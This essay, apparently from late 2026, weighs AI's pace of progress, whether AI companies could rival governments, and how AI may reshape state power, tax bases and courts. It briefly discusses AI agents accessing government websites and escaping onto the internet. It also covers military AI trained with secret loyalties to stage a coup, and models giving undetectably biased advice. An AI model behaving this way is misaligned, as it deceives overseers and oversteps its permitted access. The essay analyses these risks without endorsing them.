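Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that AI research can speed up so much on a fixed stock of chips. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives a 10–20% chance of such a loop producing enormous progress within three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Full automation is a higher bar than automating AI research, so comparing his date directly with the AI Futures Project's 2027 date exaggerates the disagreement. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that even Erdil's probability is high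 enough for society to need a plan.

METR's figures are relevant to this dispute but don't settle it. Davidson argues that AI labour has already doubled the pace of progress without being held back by a shortage of computing, which rules out the strictest bottleneck views he has seen economists endorse. But even if AI could speed up progress at most fivefold, the pace would still double before reaching that limit. A computing shortage could appear later, and some improvements may work only in larger training runs. In a revised version, Davidson adds that the speed-up may come from better coding rather than better research.

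Data from inside other companies look less dramatic. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of tasks AI can complete with 80% reliability on benchmarks and in companies' real work. The task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. If a benchmark implied that AI could handle a 40-hour task, the equivalent at OpenAI would be a task of a little over an hour. To replace human researchers, AI would have to handle the messy work that produces this gap.

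### Mathematics and the economy in 2026

AI changed mathematics within months. In 2024, Patel recalls, a model could barely solve high-school competition problems. In 2025, AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. In November, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the blogger djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

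Patel grants that AI has done better at solving existing problems than at inventing new theories. He also says AI has been especially good at finding counterexamples, but in djbinder's count of the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a smaller share of AI's results (a fifth) than of human results over the past decade (a quarter).

Change in the wider economy has been less sudden. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reported that a quarter of American businesses use AI, although the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Those who use AI may also use it rarely. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of employees used it at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

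Output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (2026). This growth was at the low end of its range for the past two years, but it could still include a modest effect from AI. If the businesses using AI produced a quarter of the country's output and each became 4% more productive in a year, they would add only one percentage point to national productivity growth.

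Software is a better test because programmers adopted AI early. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

A bottleneck could produce this pattern. If coding took 36 of the 100 days needed for a release and became 2.8 times as fast, while the other work took as long as before, the release would take about 77 days and the team could release about 30% more often. But coding activity also rises when programmers write more code for each release, so the 36 days is only an illustration.

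These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow adoption, but they don't contradict the case for speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected mathematics and computer science to accelerate first, and most businesses in the surveys were using much weaker models than the ones that solved the famous problems. The case for speed would be weaker if AI research stopped accelerating in 2027, or if companies had better models for several years and still released little more software.

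### Why research may change before medicine or manufacturing

A mathematical proof is text, and a computer can check it. A failed attempt wastes only computing time, AI can make thousands of attempts at once, and nobody needs a licence to publish the result. AI research has some of the same advantages, although its experiments use expensive chips and the largest training runs take a long time.

AI might design a promising drug in an afternoon, but researchers would still have to test it in people and wait for the results. A trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years. Approval adds more time, even in an emergency. The key US regulatory meeting on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator had to give at least 15 days' public notice.

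Physical industries also need machines that can handle objects. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse judged general-purpose robots about as dexterous as an extremely drunk person. Erdil expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an "industrial explosion" once robots can do most manual work, in which robots build factories that build more robots. A $100,000 robot working nearly round the clock could do the work of five people earning $50,000 each. Even with $25,000 a year in running costs, it would pay for itself within six months.

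But high-tech factories usually take one to three years to build, although Tesla's in Shanghai took ten months. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, an automated factory can copy itself in two years at full capacity, but uses only three-quarters of its capacity for this. The number of automated factories then doubles about every two and a half years. If one factory in a thousand were automated at the start, automated factories would match the number of all factories today in about 25 years. If their number doubled every six months, as the robot's earnings might allow, this would take five years.

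## Could AI companies come to rival governments in power?

Even an enormously rich company needs the government's permission to build. To rival a government, an AI company would need to make decisions that bind other people, or defy the government's decisions and get away with it. Companies are a long way from that today. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, no company earns as much as 1% of the world's income. Anthropic's annualized revenue of $81 billion is less than 0.1% of it.

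*The Digital Gorilla* distinguishes economic power (roughly, power over money) from epistemic (knowledge), narrative (public opinion), authoritative (binding decisions) and physical power (force). AI companies have money and knowledge, and their products influence what people believe, but governments still make the binding decisions and command the armies. Anyone who thinks companies could catch up has to explain how they would turn money and knowledge into control over laws and force.

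### Wealth and the tax base

Rich companies can gain influence by paying for lobbying and election campaigns. Carvalho also describes a less familiar route, through the tax system. Governments raise much of their revenue by taxing wages. If machines replace workers, that revenue falls just as more people need benefits, and governments have to find the money elsewhere.

Suppose taxes on wages provide $60 of every $100 a government raises, and half of that $60 disappears. If three AI companies make up the missing $30 in equal shares, each provides a tenth of the budget. Carvalho expects the companies to use this position to bargain over how the government spends its money.

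A government doesn't have to obey its biggest taxpayers, because tax is compulsory. But people and companies can sometimes move to avoid it. Carvalho gives the example of France, where a steep tax rise in 2013 drove top earners abroad and raised very little. An American AI company could keep its intellectual property in a tax haven and charge its French subsidiary for using it, which would leave little profit in France to tax. Moving a data centre or escaping a tax on sales to French customers would be much harder. AI companies would therefore have the most leverage over countries that host few data centres and whose people have little to spend.

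Carvalho also expects the American government to strengthen AI companies on purpose. To stay ahead of China, it might help finance them, limit the number of competitors, protect their models from spies, and exempt them from rules on land, energy and data. He calls the resulting partnership the "AI complex". Government backing would let the companies borrow cheaply and buy up other businesses.

He cites Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre venture led by OpenAI and three partners, as early evidence that the government was picking winners. The companies announced it at the White House in January 2025. But Anthropic, which wasn't one of the venture's leaders, later overtook OpenAI. A company that owes its position to exemptions and public money also has a lot to lose if the government withdraws them.

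### Dependence on a supplier

Once an insurer had replaced its $10 million-a-year claims staff with cheaper AI, a monopoly supplier could raise the price, a risk economists call the hold-up problem. If hiring and training a new department would cost $5 million, going back to people would cost $15 million in the first year, so the supplier could charge almost $15 million for that year's AI.

If a benefits agency had no other way to pay pensioners, its AI supplier could also ask for something other than money, such as government approval of a merger. Carvalho suggests that AI companies acting together could stage the equivalent of a national strike by cutting off a whole country, or punish particular critics by denying them the best models. They could also give a critic a slightly worse model, which would be hard for the critic to prove.

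These threats work only if customers have no alternative. Carvalho accepts that if AGI turns out to be cheap to build and run, small organisations could run their own and the companies would lose this coercive power. For now, a ministry that lost access to Claude or GPT could switch to an open-weight model some months behind them, which would be inconvenient but hardly a reason to give up control of policy. Carvalho adds that governments might remove this option by restricting open models for security reasons.

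The US military already depends on private companies' AI. During the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, Palantir's Maven system helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Officials quoted in press reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By November 26, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

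Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault in the strike, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Palantir's Maven system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

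A human decision is a check only if the human has time to make it. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. A single officer could barely have read a summary of each, while fifty officers working in parallel could have spent over an hour on each. Without the Pentagon's findings, the public can't tell which is closer to what happened, or whether more time would have saved the school.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that Palantir or Anthropic chose the targets or threatened to withdraw its software. Amodei's answer suggests that the military knew far more about how it used Claude than Anthropic did. An officer can blame the software, and a supplier can blame the data or the officer, so the case is better evidence that responsibility becomes hard to assign than that companies have taken over military decisions.

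### Advice that nobody can check

80,000 Hours describes an invented company, Apex AI, that gains power without threatening anyone. In 2029, Apex automates AI research. The American government, afraid of China, merges all the country's AI development into a secret programme called Project Fortress. Apex gets three of the nine seats on the council that runs it, and provides the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

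In one scenario, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue by 2032. The president proposes to block a merger between two rival AI companies, Apex and Paradox, which would control 60% of the computing power used for American AI. The council's models predict that blocking the merger would wreck the economy and let China overtake the United States. Voters consult their AI assistants, which Apex and Paradox make, and hear that the merger is good for the country. The president quietly drops the proposal.

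In this story, the president keeps the legal power to stop the merger, but the government doesn't use it because the advice it gets is biased in Apex's favour and nobody can tell. A company could even train such a bias into a model by accident. Listing the legal powers governments have over companies therefore doesn't answer this concern.

But the story only works if almost everyone relies on two companies and the bias is too subtle for any other model to detect. Today a minister can put the same question to Claude, GPT, Gemini and a Chinese open-weight model, and then ask an economist. If their answers differ, the minister at least knows the merger's merits are disputed. Comparing answers would work less well against a bias that all AI companies share, such as a preference for light regulation of AI.

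80,000 Hours calls this kind of interference the least studied of the dangers it describes, and says AI may not be much more persuasive than people. I still think such interference is the most important step in the argument, because a company that influenced officials' judgement would not need to defy them.

### Models that outsiders haven't seen

Internal deployment gives a company another advantage. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first and never release some of them. These systems may have fewer safeguards than public versions, and only a few employees may have access to them. Stix and colleagues worry that this could let a company accumulate power without anyone outside noticing.

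Large projects have needed many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, as 80,000 Hours points out, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. Employees can refuse to help, resign or talk to a journalist. A company that used AI for the same work would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

Code-breaking is a good test because governments long specialized in it. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, which is based on problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. The United States has adopted forms of it to protect data against future quantum computers. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that unreleased Claude models had found a new attack.

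The attack matters because the work it requires grows more slowly than that of older attacks as the lattice's blocks get bigger. As a simplified example, suppose an older attack takes 2^n steps, where n is the size of each block. Doubling n from 256 to 512 multiplies the work by 2^256, a number with 78 digits. If the new attack takes n^(log₂ n) steps, the same change multiplies the work by only about 131,000. Making the blocks bigger would then add much less protection than cryptographers had thought.

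The attack remains impractical. Anthropic showed the results to several outside cryptographers two weeks before publication. They concluded in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that even 2^1000 operations on a quantum computer would fall far short of breaking the weakest versions of the American standards. Older attacks need much less computation and are already hopeless. The standards also keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding more blocks, so the new attack's slower growth in computation doesn't directly apply to them.

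The group expects the attack to improve and wants organisations to choose the strongest version of the standards they can use. It also advises combining systems based on different mathematics, so that one discovery can't break both. Some of Anthropic's other results were reassuring, because they strengthened the case for lattices without the special structure the attack exploits.

Three days after publication, the government's standards agency said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its new standards, and it urged organisations to adopt them faster (NIST, 2026). That is quick for a public agency, though the outside experts' assessment was already available.

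The more serious discoveries are still secret. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results. The companies had reported them to the government and consulted it on what to make public and when. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that officials confirmed on December 2 that the discoveries affect systems now in use but pose no "immediate and widespread threat".

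In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026), an independent security expert, complains that NIST's statement names no affected algorithm and seems to address only the published lattice work. Soghoian also asks whether the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking agency, already knew about the weaknesses. If it didn't, private companies had found weaknesses that the country's own code-breakers had missed.

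The companies remained under government control despite their discoveries. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request (Reuters, in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). The NSA has also proposed that people doing sensitive work of this kind need security clearances, and that it see important findings first. Sam Altman said the government was right to make these decisions. Reuters couldn't establish whether the proposals would become formal rules.

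Three of the most advanced AI companies in the world stopped valuable research because an agency asked them to, which is strong evidence that they do not currently rival the American government in power. But the government could act on the weaknesses the two companies discovered because the companies reported them, and a company that wanted to exploit or sell such a weakness would have kept quiet.

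Existing law may already cover AI models that companies use only internally. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union and found that "deploy" could usually be read to include more than a public release. However, regulators must know that a model exists before they can apply the law to it.

### Who decides inside an AI company?

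If companies did become that powerful, it would matter a great deal who controlled them. Shareholders normally elect a company's board and can replace it. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public sets out a different arrangement, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, 2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by a company they own.

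An investor who bought every other share would still lose any of those votes if the founders' holding company voted the other way. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but this won't reduce their voting power. If they began with a tenth of the company between them, for example, they would end up with 2% of its value and still have 50.1% of the vote. They lose this control if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

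This structure makes it harder for investors to force Anthropic to release a dangerous model for profit. It would also prevent ordinary shareholders from overruling a bad decision that the founders and trustees made together. The trust divides power within the company, but nobody outside it elects the trustees. Employees and customers could still object, but only a government could compel the company to change course.

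### What governments can still do

A national government has many ways to compel a company within its borders. Its courts can award damages against the company, order it to hand over documents and send its executives to prison. Its police can enter a data centre, and no AI company has an army to stop them. Officials also decide whether the company may build in the country and connect to the electricity grid.

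Governments can also control whom a company sells to. In 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's latest models, Mythos and Fable. In a war, a government can take over production. Carvalho notes that Henry Ford's factories switched from cars to bombers during the Second World War.

AI companies also need the law to protect them. Anthropic's contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing are worth little unless courts enforce them. Its models are files that a thief could copy, and Carvalho expects companies to need the state's help to defend their models against foreign spies. Stix and colleagues suggest that companies might tell officials more about their internal models in return for energy and better security.

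The hold-up problem can work against the companies too. Before building a data centre, a company can play countries off against one another and demand low taxes. Once it has spent $50 billion on one, it can't easily leave if the government raises its taxes or tightens the rules. A government that did this often would deter future investors, but the threat of doing it gives the government some bargaining power.

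Most countries have much less of this power than the United States. Belgium can't requisition a data centre in Tennessee, although it can ban a product or fine a local subsidiary. A few smaller places have unusual leverage because they control part of the supply chain. Carvalho notes that one Dutch company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one company in Taiwan manufactures 92% of advanced processors. For a country with neither chips nor data centres, an American AI company backed by the American government could be a more powerful opponent than either alone.

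Even in the United States, these powers depend on soldiers and officials carrying out orders. 80,000 Hours suggests that someone could train military AI to be secretly loyal to a company or a small group, then use it to stage a coup. It accepts that this sounds far-fetched and that armies would probably be careful, but thinks even rigorous testing could miss such loyalties. A company would still need its AI to control enough of the armed forces, which goes far beyond supplying software that helps officers choose targets.

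Companies have the most room to act while officials don't know what the companies can do, or are still deciding how to respond. If AI research speeds up a great deal, a six-month delay could matter much more than it does now. But a company that got six months ahead would still need electricity from the grid.

### Would government control spread power or concentrate it?

Governments may take control of AGI before companies can rival them. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a 2025 forum post, argues that governments will want control as soon as they see AGI as a route to military power, as they did with nuclear weapons. The post argues that outright nationalisation is unlikely because it is too clumsy. In its scenario, a couple of officials would instead visit each lab and ask, politely and unofficially, to follow its progress. If AGI seemed close, governments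 could then use export laws, secrecy rules or emergency powers over industry to take partial or full control.

The author isn't a legal expert and got the list of relevant laws from AI models, so it shows what a government might try, not whether a court would allow it. But the NSA's requests to the labs look a lot like the visit imagined in the post, and they went further because the labs stopped work. The author had thought intelligence agencies were unlikely to be the ones to act inside the United States.

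Control at home may not stop a technology from spreading. The post notes that governments greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons and had some success with missiles, but failed to control cryptography. Soghoian told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math", and expects foreign companies to do the research that American ones can't. The pause has set Anthropic back nearly two months, one of the sources said, and by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind. The post suggests that the United States and China might cooperate to keep AGI from everyone else, much as the Americans and Soviets did with nuclear weapons. It also warns that government control could make the race between the two countries more hostile.

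The post's main argument for government control is that fewer AGI projects would mean fewer chances for somebody to be reckless or malicious. But it would also leave fewer people able to resist a bad decision. If three companies have similar models, each can expose or compete with the others, and the government can restrain all three. If the government merges them into one secret project, the officials in charge have both the best AI and the power of the state. 80,000 Hours accepts that stronger oversight of companies could make it easier for officials to seize power, especially if they trained military AI to obey a president instead of the law.

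A government could limit this danger by putting control under laws that courts and legislators can enforce, and by giving more than one institution access to the best models. The NSA's approach so far has been much more secretive. As Soghoian understands it, the people who know about the weaknesses have promised not to discuss them. He argues that NIST should speak for the government instead. One of Reuters' sources said the proposed restrictions could classify some non-American cryptographers' own work and forbid them to read it.

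## Would AI make the state stronger or weaker?

A government that can tell AI companies what to do may still struggle to govern everyone else. Criminals, campaigners and tax advisers will have powerful AI, but so will the police and the tax office. The state could become stronger or weaker depending on who uses AI better.

A stronger state isn't always better for its people, so Bullock and colleagues ask whether AGI would keep a society inside the narrow corridor, the balance between state and society in which liberty survives. The corridor is narrow because both sides keep trying to gain power. Shopkeepers want police who can catch burglars, but don't want the police reading their private messages. If the police get better surveillance tools, the shopkeepers need courts that can keep the police in check.

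New technology can upset this balance. Bullock and colleagues cite research suggesting that factory work made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress, which gave ordinary people more power over elites. Democracies adapted with social insurance and formal wage bargaining. AGI could push a country towards a despotic state that watches everyone, or towards an absent one that can't keep order because private groups have better AI than officials.

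AI's effect on the state depends largely on what officials can see, which the political scientist James C. Scott called legibility. Governments can regulate only what they can measure. Electronic payments made economies such as India's more legible and helped to suppress black markets, but Bitcoin gave money launderers a new tool. AI could likewise help governments search every payment for signs of fraud, or help fraudsters invent false identities and tangled company structures.

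### Officials, agencies and elections

Bullock and colleagues look for these dangers in single decisions, agency structure and democratic processes. Their example of a single decision is a tax audit. The American tax agency uses software that automatically starts audits of people who claim a tax credit for low-paid workers. The software selects them because their returns are simple enough for fixed rules, and the audits fall disproportionately on Black single mothers. A more capable system could take a family's circumstances into account. It could also analyze a millionaire's return, which the current software can't do.

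The same ability could make enforcement oppressive. In 2022, American regulators had Tesla recall self-driving software that had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs. Police officers usually ignore this at an empty junction. If a driver did it once a day, the fine was $100, and the police caught one case in a thousand, the driver would pay about $37 a year on average. If AI cameras caught every case, the driver would owe $36,500 a year under the same law. Bullock and colleagues see one benefit in this, because legislators would have to repeal rules that were tolerable only when nobody fully enforced them.

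Automation could also centralise control of government agencies. Caseworkers in a traditional welfare office meet claimants and use their judgement, but in what researchers call a system-level bureaucracy, software makes the decisions and few or no caseworkers remain. AGI could extend this to almost any government task. A minister who wanted to cut off benefits unlawfully would then need the cooperation of a few people who control the software, rather than thousands of caseworkers. Bullock and colleagues suggest that this centralisation of control may be the most important concern about automated agencies.

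AI could give citizens more say as well. Researchers have begun to build simple "digital twins", models that predict a person's political preferences and might one day vote on their behalf. Even if the twins were right 99% of the time, their mistakes could decide a close election. Random mistakes would nearly cancel out across a country, but if every mistake favoured the same one of two parties, the gap between the parties would move by two percentage points. Bullock and colleagues also worry that people who leave politics to a twin would lose the chance to take part meaningfully.

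### The case for a weaker state

Samuel Hammond, one of Bullock's co-authors, had earlier argued that AI would weaken liberal governments relative to private organisations. In his essays for the Foundation for American Innovation, he imagines an AI lie detector that is almost never wrong. American police couldn't simply use it on a suspect, because the Constitution protects people from being forced to incriminate themselves. Private organisations mostly don't face that limit. A law does stop employers from requiring lie-detector tests, but it would be hard to enforce if a hidden camera could detect lies. Private organisations also adopt AI faster than governments do, so Hammond expects them to gain most of the new power to monitor people.

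Hammond also expects private services to replace public ones. His model is the airport, where people accept searches and face scanners they would resent in the street. As AI makes it easier to cause harm, people may pay to live and work in places that keep the harm out. He imagines neighbourhoods with their own drones, schools with AI tutors, and AI arbitrators that settle a dispute in an afternoon.

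Hammond's small-scale example is ride-hailing, where apps took over from public commissions much of the job of policing drivers. He notes that traditional taxis often survive only because of privileges such as special access to airports.

But private services work best where everyone involved has signed up, as passengers do with a ride-hailing app. They could replace a taxi commission much more easily than an army or a criminal court, where the accused burglar never agreed to arbitration. Ride-hailing companies also rely on public roads, and a passenger attacked by a driver will still call the police.

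Hammond, who was an anarchist as a teenager, doesn't welcome a weaker state. He compares Switzerland, which is very decentralised but has strong institutions, with Afghanistan, where people turned to the Taliban for order because the government was weak.

### Are courts and agencies being overwhelmed?

In a denial-of-service attack, a hacker sends a website so many requests that it can't respond to real visitors. Hammond discussed similar attacks on courts and regulators in an interview with Forethought. If AI makes lawsuits almost free to write, thousands of people with separate grievances could overwhelm a court without planning to.

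Even a small excess of cases causes long delays if it lasts. Suppose a court can decide 1,000 cases a year and receives 1,100. The backlog grows by 100 a year, and after ten years a new case waits a year.

More Americans are going to court without a lawyer. *Pro Se Automation* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that such cases had long made up about 11% of non-prisoner federal civil cases but reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found almost the same increase. Among civil-rights and similar complaints that people wrote without a standard form, about 14% showed signs of AI drafting.

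This doesn't prove that AI caused the increase. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts notes in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that consumer debt has also risen, and that filings by people without lawyers rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, a period that includes the Great Recession. But *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) found a much larger recent rise, 86% in three years, and no rise in California's small-claims courts, where lawyers may not appear and the claim is a one-page form. If hard times were the main cause, small claims would probably have risen too. AI is a better explanation because it helps most where writing the complaint used to be difficult.

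The courts don't yet seem to be overwhelmed. Between the 2022 and 2025 fiscal years, federal cases involving someone without a lawyer rose from 22,234 to 41,377. Cases in which everyone had a lawyer rose from 169,308 to 205,232, which accounts for about two-thirds of the total increase. The 2022 total was also unusually low, and the 2025 total was only about 4% higher than in 2019.

Cases without lawyers may take up more of a judge's time, but Cohen-Sasson found courts were more likely to dismiss complaints with signs of AI drafting, and to do so at an earlier stage. AI has helped more people start cases, but people without lawyers apparently weren't winning more often. 404 Media's *people using ai to represent themselves in court are clogging the system* quotes Shah and Levy's warning that a surge in cases could still overwhelm courts, which depend on human judgement at every stage.

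State courts, which handle nearly all American cases, are harder to assess. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints that researchers examined from Santa Clara County in 2026, up from almost none in 2022. The figure leaves out debt-collection cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. Because one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings, the researchers calibrated their method on filings that cited invented cases. Their result doesn't show whether the courts are receiving more complaints.

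Judges can restrict filings by the worst offenders. In November 2026, a Florida appeals court barred a disbarred lawyer from filing documents for himself after he allegedly "flooded" a trial court, often with AI-generated text (Hill, 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*). Such a ban doesn't help when hundreds of people each file one document.

Government agencies had a similar problem before AI could write well. American agencies must invite public comments on most proposed rules, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important comment. *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (Broughel, 2026) cites an investigation of the 2017 repeal of net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. The investigation found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake. The agency still repealed the rule,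 but the fake comments made it much harder for officials to find out what the public thought.

### How Hammond's forecasts have fared

Hammond's 2023 scenario for the Foundation for American Innovation assumes that the American government hardly changes while AI keeps improving. For 2024 to 2027, he forecast faster science, which has certainly happened in mathematics, and job losses like the corporate downsizing of the late 1990s. White-collar employment has fallen, but mostly because companies held back on hiring rather than laying people off, and AI is only one possible cause.

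He predicted that AI agents would escape onto the internet and infect computers, much as the Morris worm did in 1988. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that its agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator. This is close to his prediction, though the agents he described spread malware. He was wrong, at least so far, about a global rush to nationalise computing power, since private companies still own the largest American data centres. He also thought that AI would produce the vast majority of online content, which would probably be hard to check, judging by the trouble Stanford's researchers had with a few court complaints.

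Hammond expected compulsory safety tests for the most powerful models between 2028 and 2031. Görgen describes a weaker arrangement that AI executives and President Trump signed on September 29, 2026. It is only "morally binding", leaves audits to the companies' boards, and gives no public authority the power to impose sanctions. Hammond also thought that the biggest models would be easy to control, but the incident with OpenAI's agents makes this less likely.

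Hammond didn't expect AI-assisted lawsuits to overwhelm the courts until 2032 to 2035. The rise in self-represented cases has therefore come early, though the courts are still far from collapse. He has been right about the technology more often than about the state, but most of his forecasts about the state aren't due until the 2030s.

### Railways, telegraphs and a bigger government

Hammond also cites contrary historical evidence from Mastrorocco and Teso's study of how railways and telegraphs helped the American federal bureaucracy grow. Before the lines arrived, politicians in Washington knew little about what federal officials a thousand miles away were doing. Mastrorocco and Teso associate these conditions with "small, personalistic state organizations based on networks of trust".

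Railways reached different areas at different times, so Mastrorocco and Teso could compare places that already had them with places that didn't. This comparison is better evidence than a national trend, because much else grew during the nineteenth century. But railways also brought settlers and trade, which gave officials more to do, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth came from closer supervision.

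AI could make supervision much easier again. Hammond thinks regulators might write far more detailed rules while employing far fewer people, because software would check compliance automatically. A government could then become more powerful as its staff shrank, so the number of officials would be a poor measure of its strength.

A technology can also weaken states before it strengthens them. The printing press led to civil wars and uprisings, and Hammond thinks it ultimately drove the rise of the modern nation-state. More recently, the internet helped protesters bring down governments in the Arab Spring. China's leaders studied the revolts in Cairo and Tunisia and responded by spending more on internet surveillance to tighten their control.

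Dictators may gain the most from using AI to supervise officials. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) explains that a dictator needs generals and police chiefs, but the most capable ones are also best placed to stage a coup. Dictators therefore often choose loyal mediocrities and govern badly as a result. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that AI could free dictators from this trade-off by watching officials for suspicious changes in their spending or meetings, or by replacing them.

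### A state that needs its citizens less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments have looked after their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A country that wanted skilled workers had to build schools, and one that wanted a motivated army had a reason to extend political rights. Even autocrats had to educate people, and Kulveit and colleagues think this education helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies about two generations later.

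AI could remove the reasons governments have to serve their citizens. If AI produced most of the tax revenue, a government would lose less by neglecting its schools. If machines did the work of soldiers and police, nobody would be there to refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Surveillance could let the authorities stop a protest before it began. If AI wrote and applied the laws, people might not understand them without AI of their own. All of this could happen without a rebellious AI or a plot by politicians, if each department kept choosing the cheaper and more reliable option.

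Such a country might seem well run, with less crime, less petty corruption and regular elections. People might not discover how little influence they had until they wanted something their leaders didn't want to give them.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to countries that depend on oil revenue. Their governments don't need to tax citizens much, so they can ignore them and use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Hammond takes a more favourable view of one oil-rich country, the United Arab Emirates. In an interview with Forethought, he discussed it as a preview of government in an age of plenty. When his interviewer said that conditions were presumably different for guest workers, he replied that they were better than in some neighbouring countries.

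Oil money doesn't always have this effect. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Pensioners in many democracies pay little tax on wages and don't serve in the army, yet politicians work hard for their votes. These cases suggest that established political rights can outlast the economic need for the people who hold them. But Norway still needs its workers, and pensioners live among younger people whom the government needs. There has not yet been a democracy that didn't need most of its citizens' work.

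Paying everyone a generous income would protect them from poverty but might not solve the problem. Kulveit and colleagues point out that it would also give the government economic power over the people it pays. A government that relies on wage taxes has to worry about a general strike, but people who relied on a monthly government payment instead of wages would lose that leverage and could be threatened with losing the payment.

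### What would happen to tax revenue?

Hammond expects tax revenue to fall as income shifts from workers to owners of capital. Suppose a country taxes wages at 30% and income from capital at 15%. If workers receive $60 of every $100 of output, the government collects $18 from wages and $6 from capital, or $24 in total. If workers' share falls to $20, it collects $6 from wages and $12 from capital, or $18 in total.

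But AI would presumably also make the economy grow. If output doubles to $200, 18% of it is $36, which is 50% more than the $24 the government collected before. Output has to grow by only a third to keep revenue at $24. The government would run short of revenue mainly if wages fell before the growth arrived.

Workers could still be worse off. Their share of the doubled output is $40, of which they keep $28 after tax, $14 less than the $42 they kept before. The government has gained $12. Even if it gave them all of that extra revenue, they would have $2 less than before, though AI might also have made many things cheaper.

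The sources of government revenue also change. Wages supply three-quarters of revenue at first but only a third after the shift, however much the economy grows. A treasury could therefore be richer than ever while depending much less on its citizens' work, which is what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

All this assumes that the government can collect the tax. Hammond expects AI accountants to hide income in convoluted partnerships until the tax agency can audit hardly anyone. If half of the capital income in the doubled economy escaped tax, revenue would fall back to $24. Bullock and colleagues expect AI to help the tax agency understand complicated returns, which would make the tax easier to collect. A government could also raise its tax on capital, if that didn't drive investment abroad.

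### Would a more capable bureaucracy govern better?

Some people hope that AI will make much of the bureaucracy unnecessary. Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, another of Bullock's co-authors, writes in a personal capacity in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* about AI agents that bargain on people's behalf. A city might no longer need one closing time for every bar, because a bar's agent could pay the neighbours' agents $5 a night for permission to play music until 1 a.m. But someone would first have to decide whether the neighbours have a right to quiet, and someone would have to step in if the bar didn't pay.

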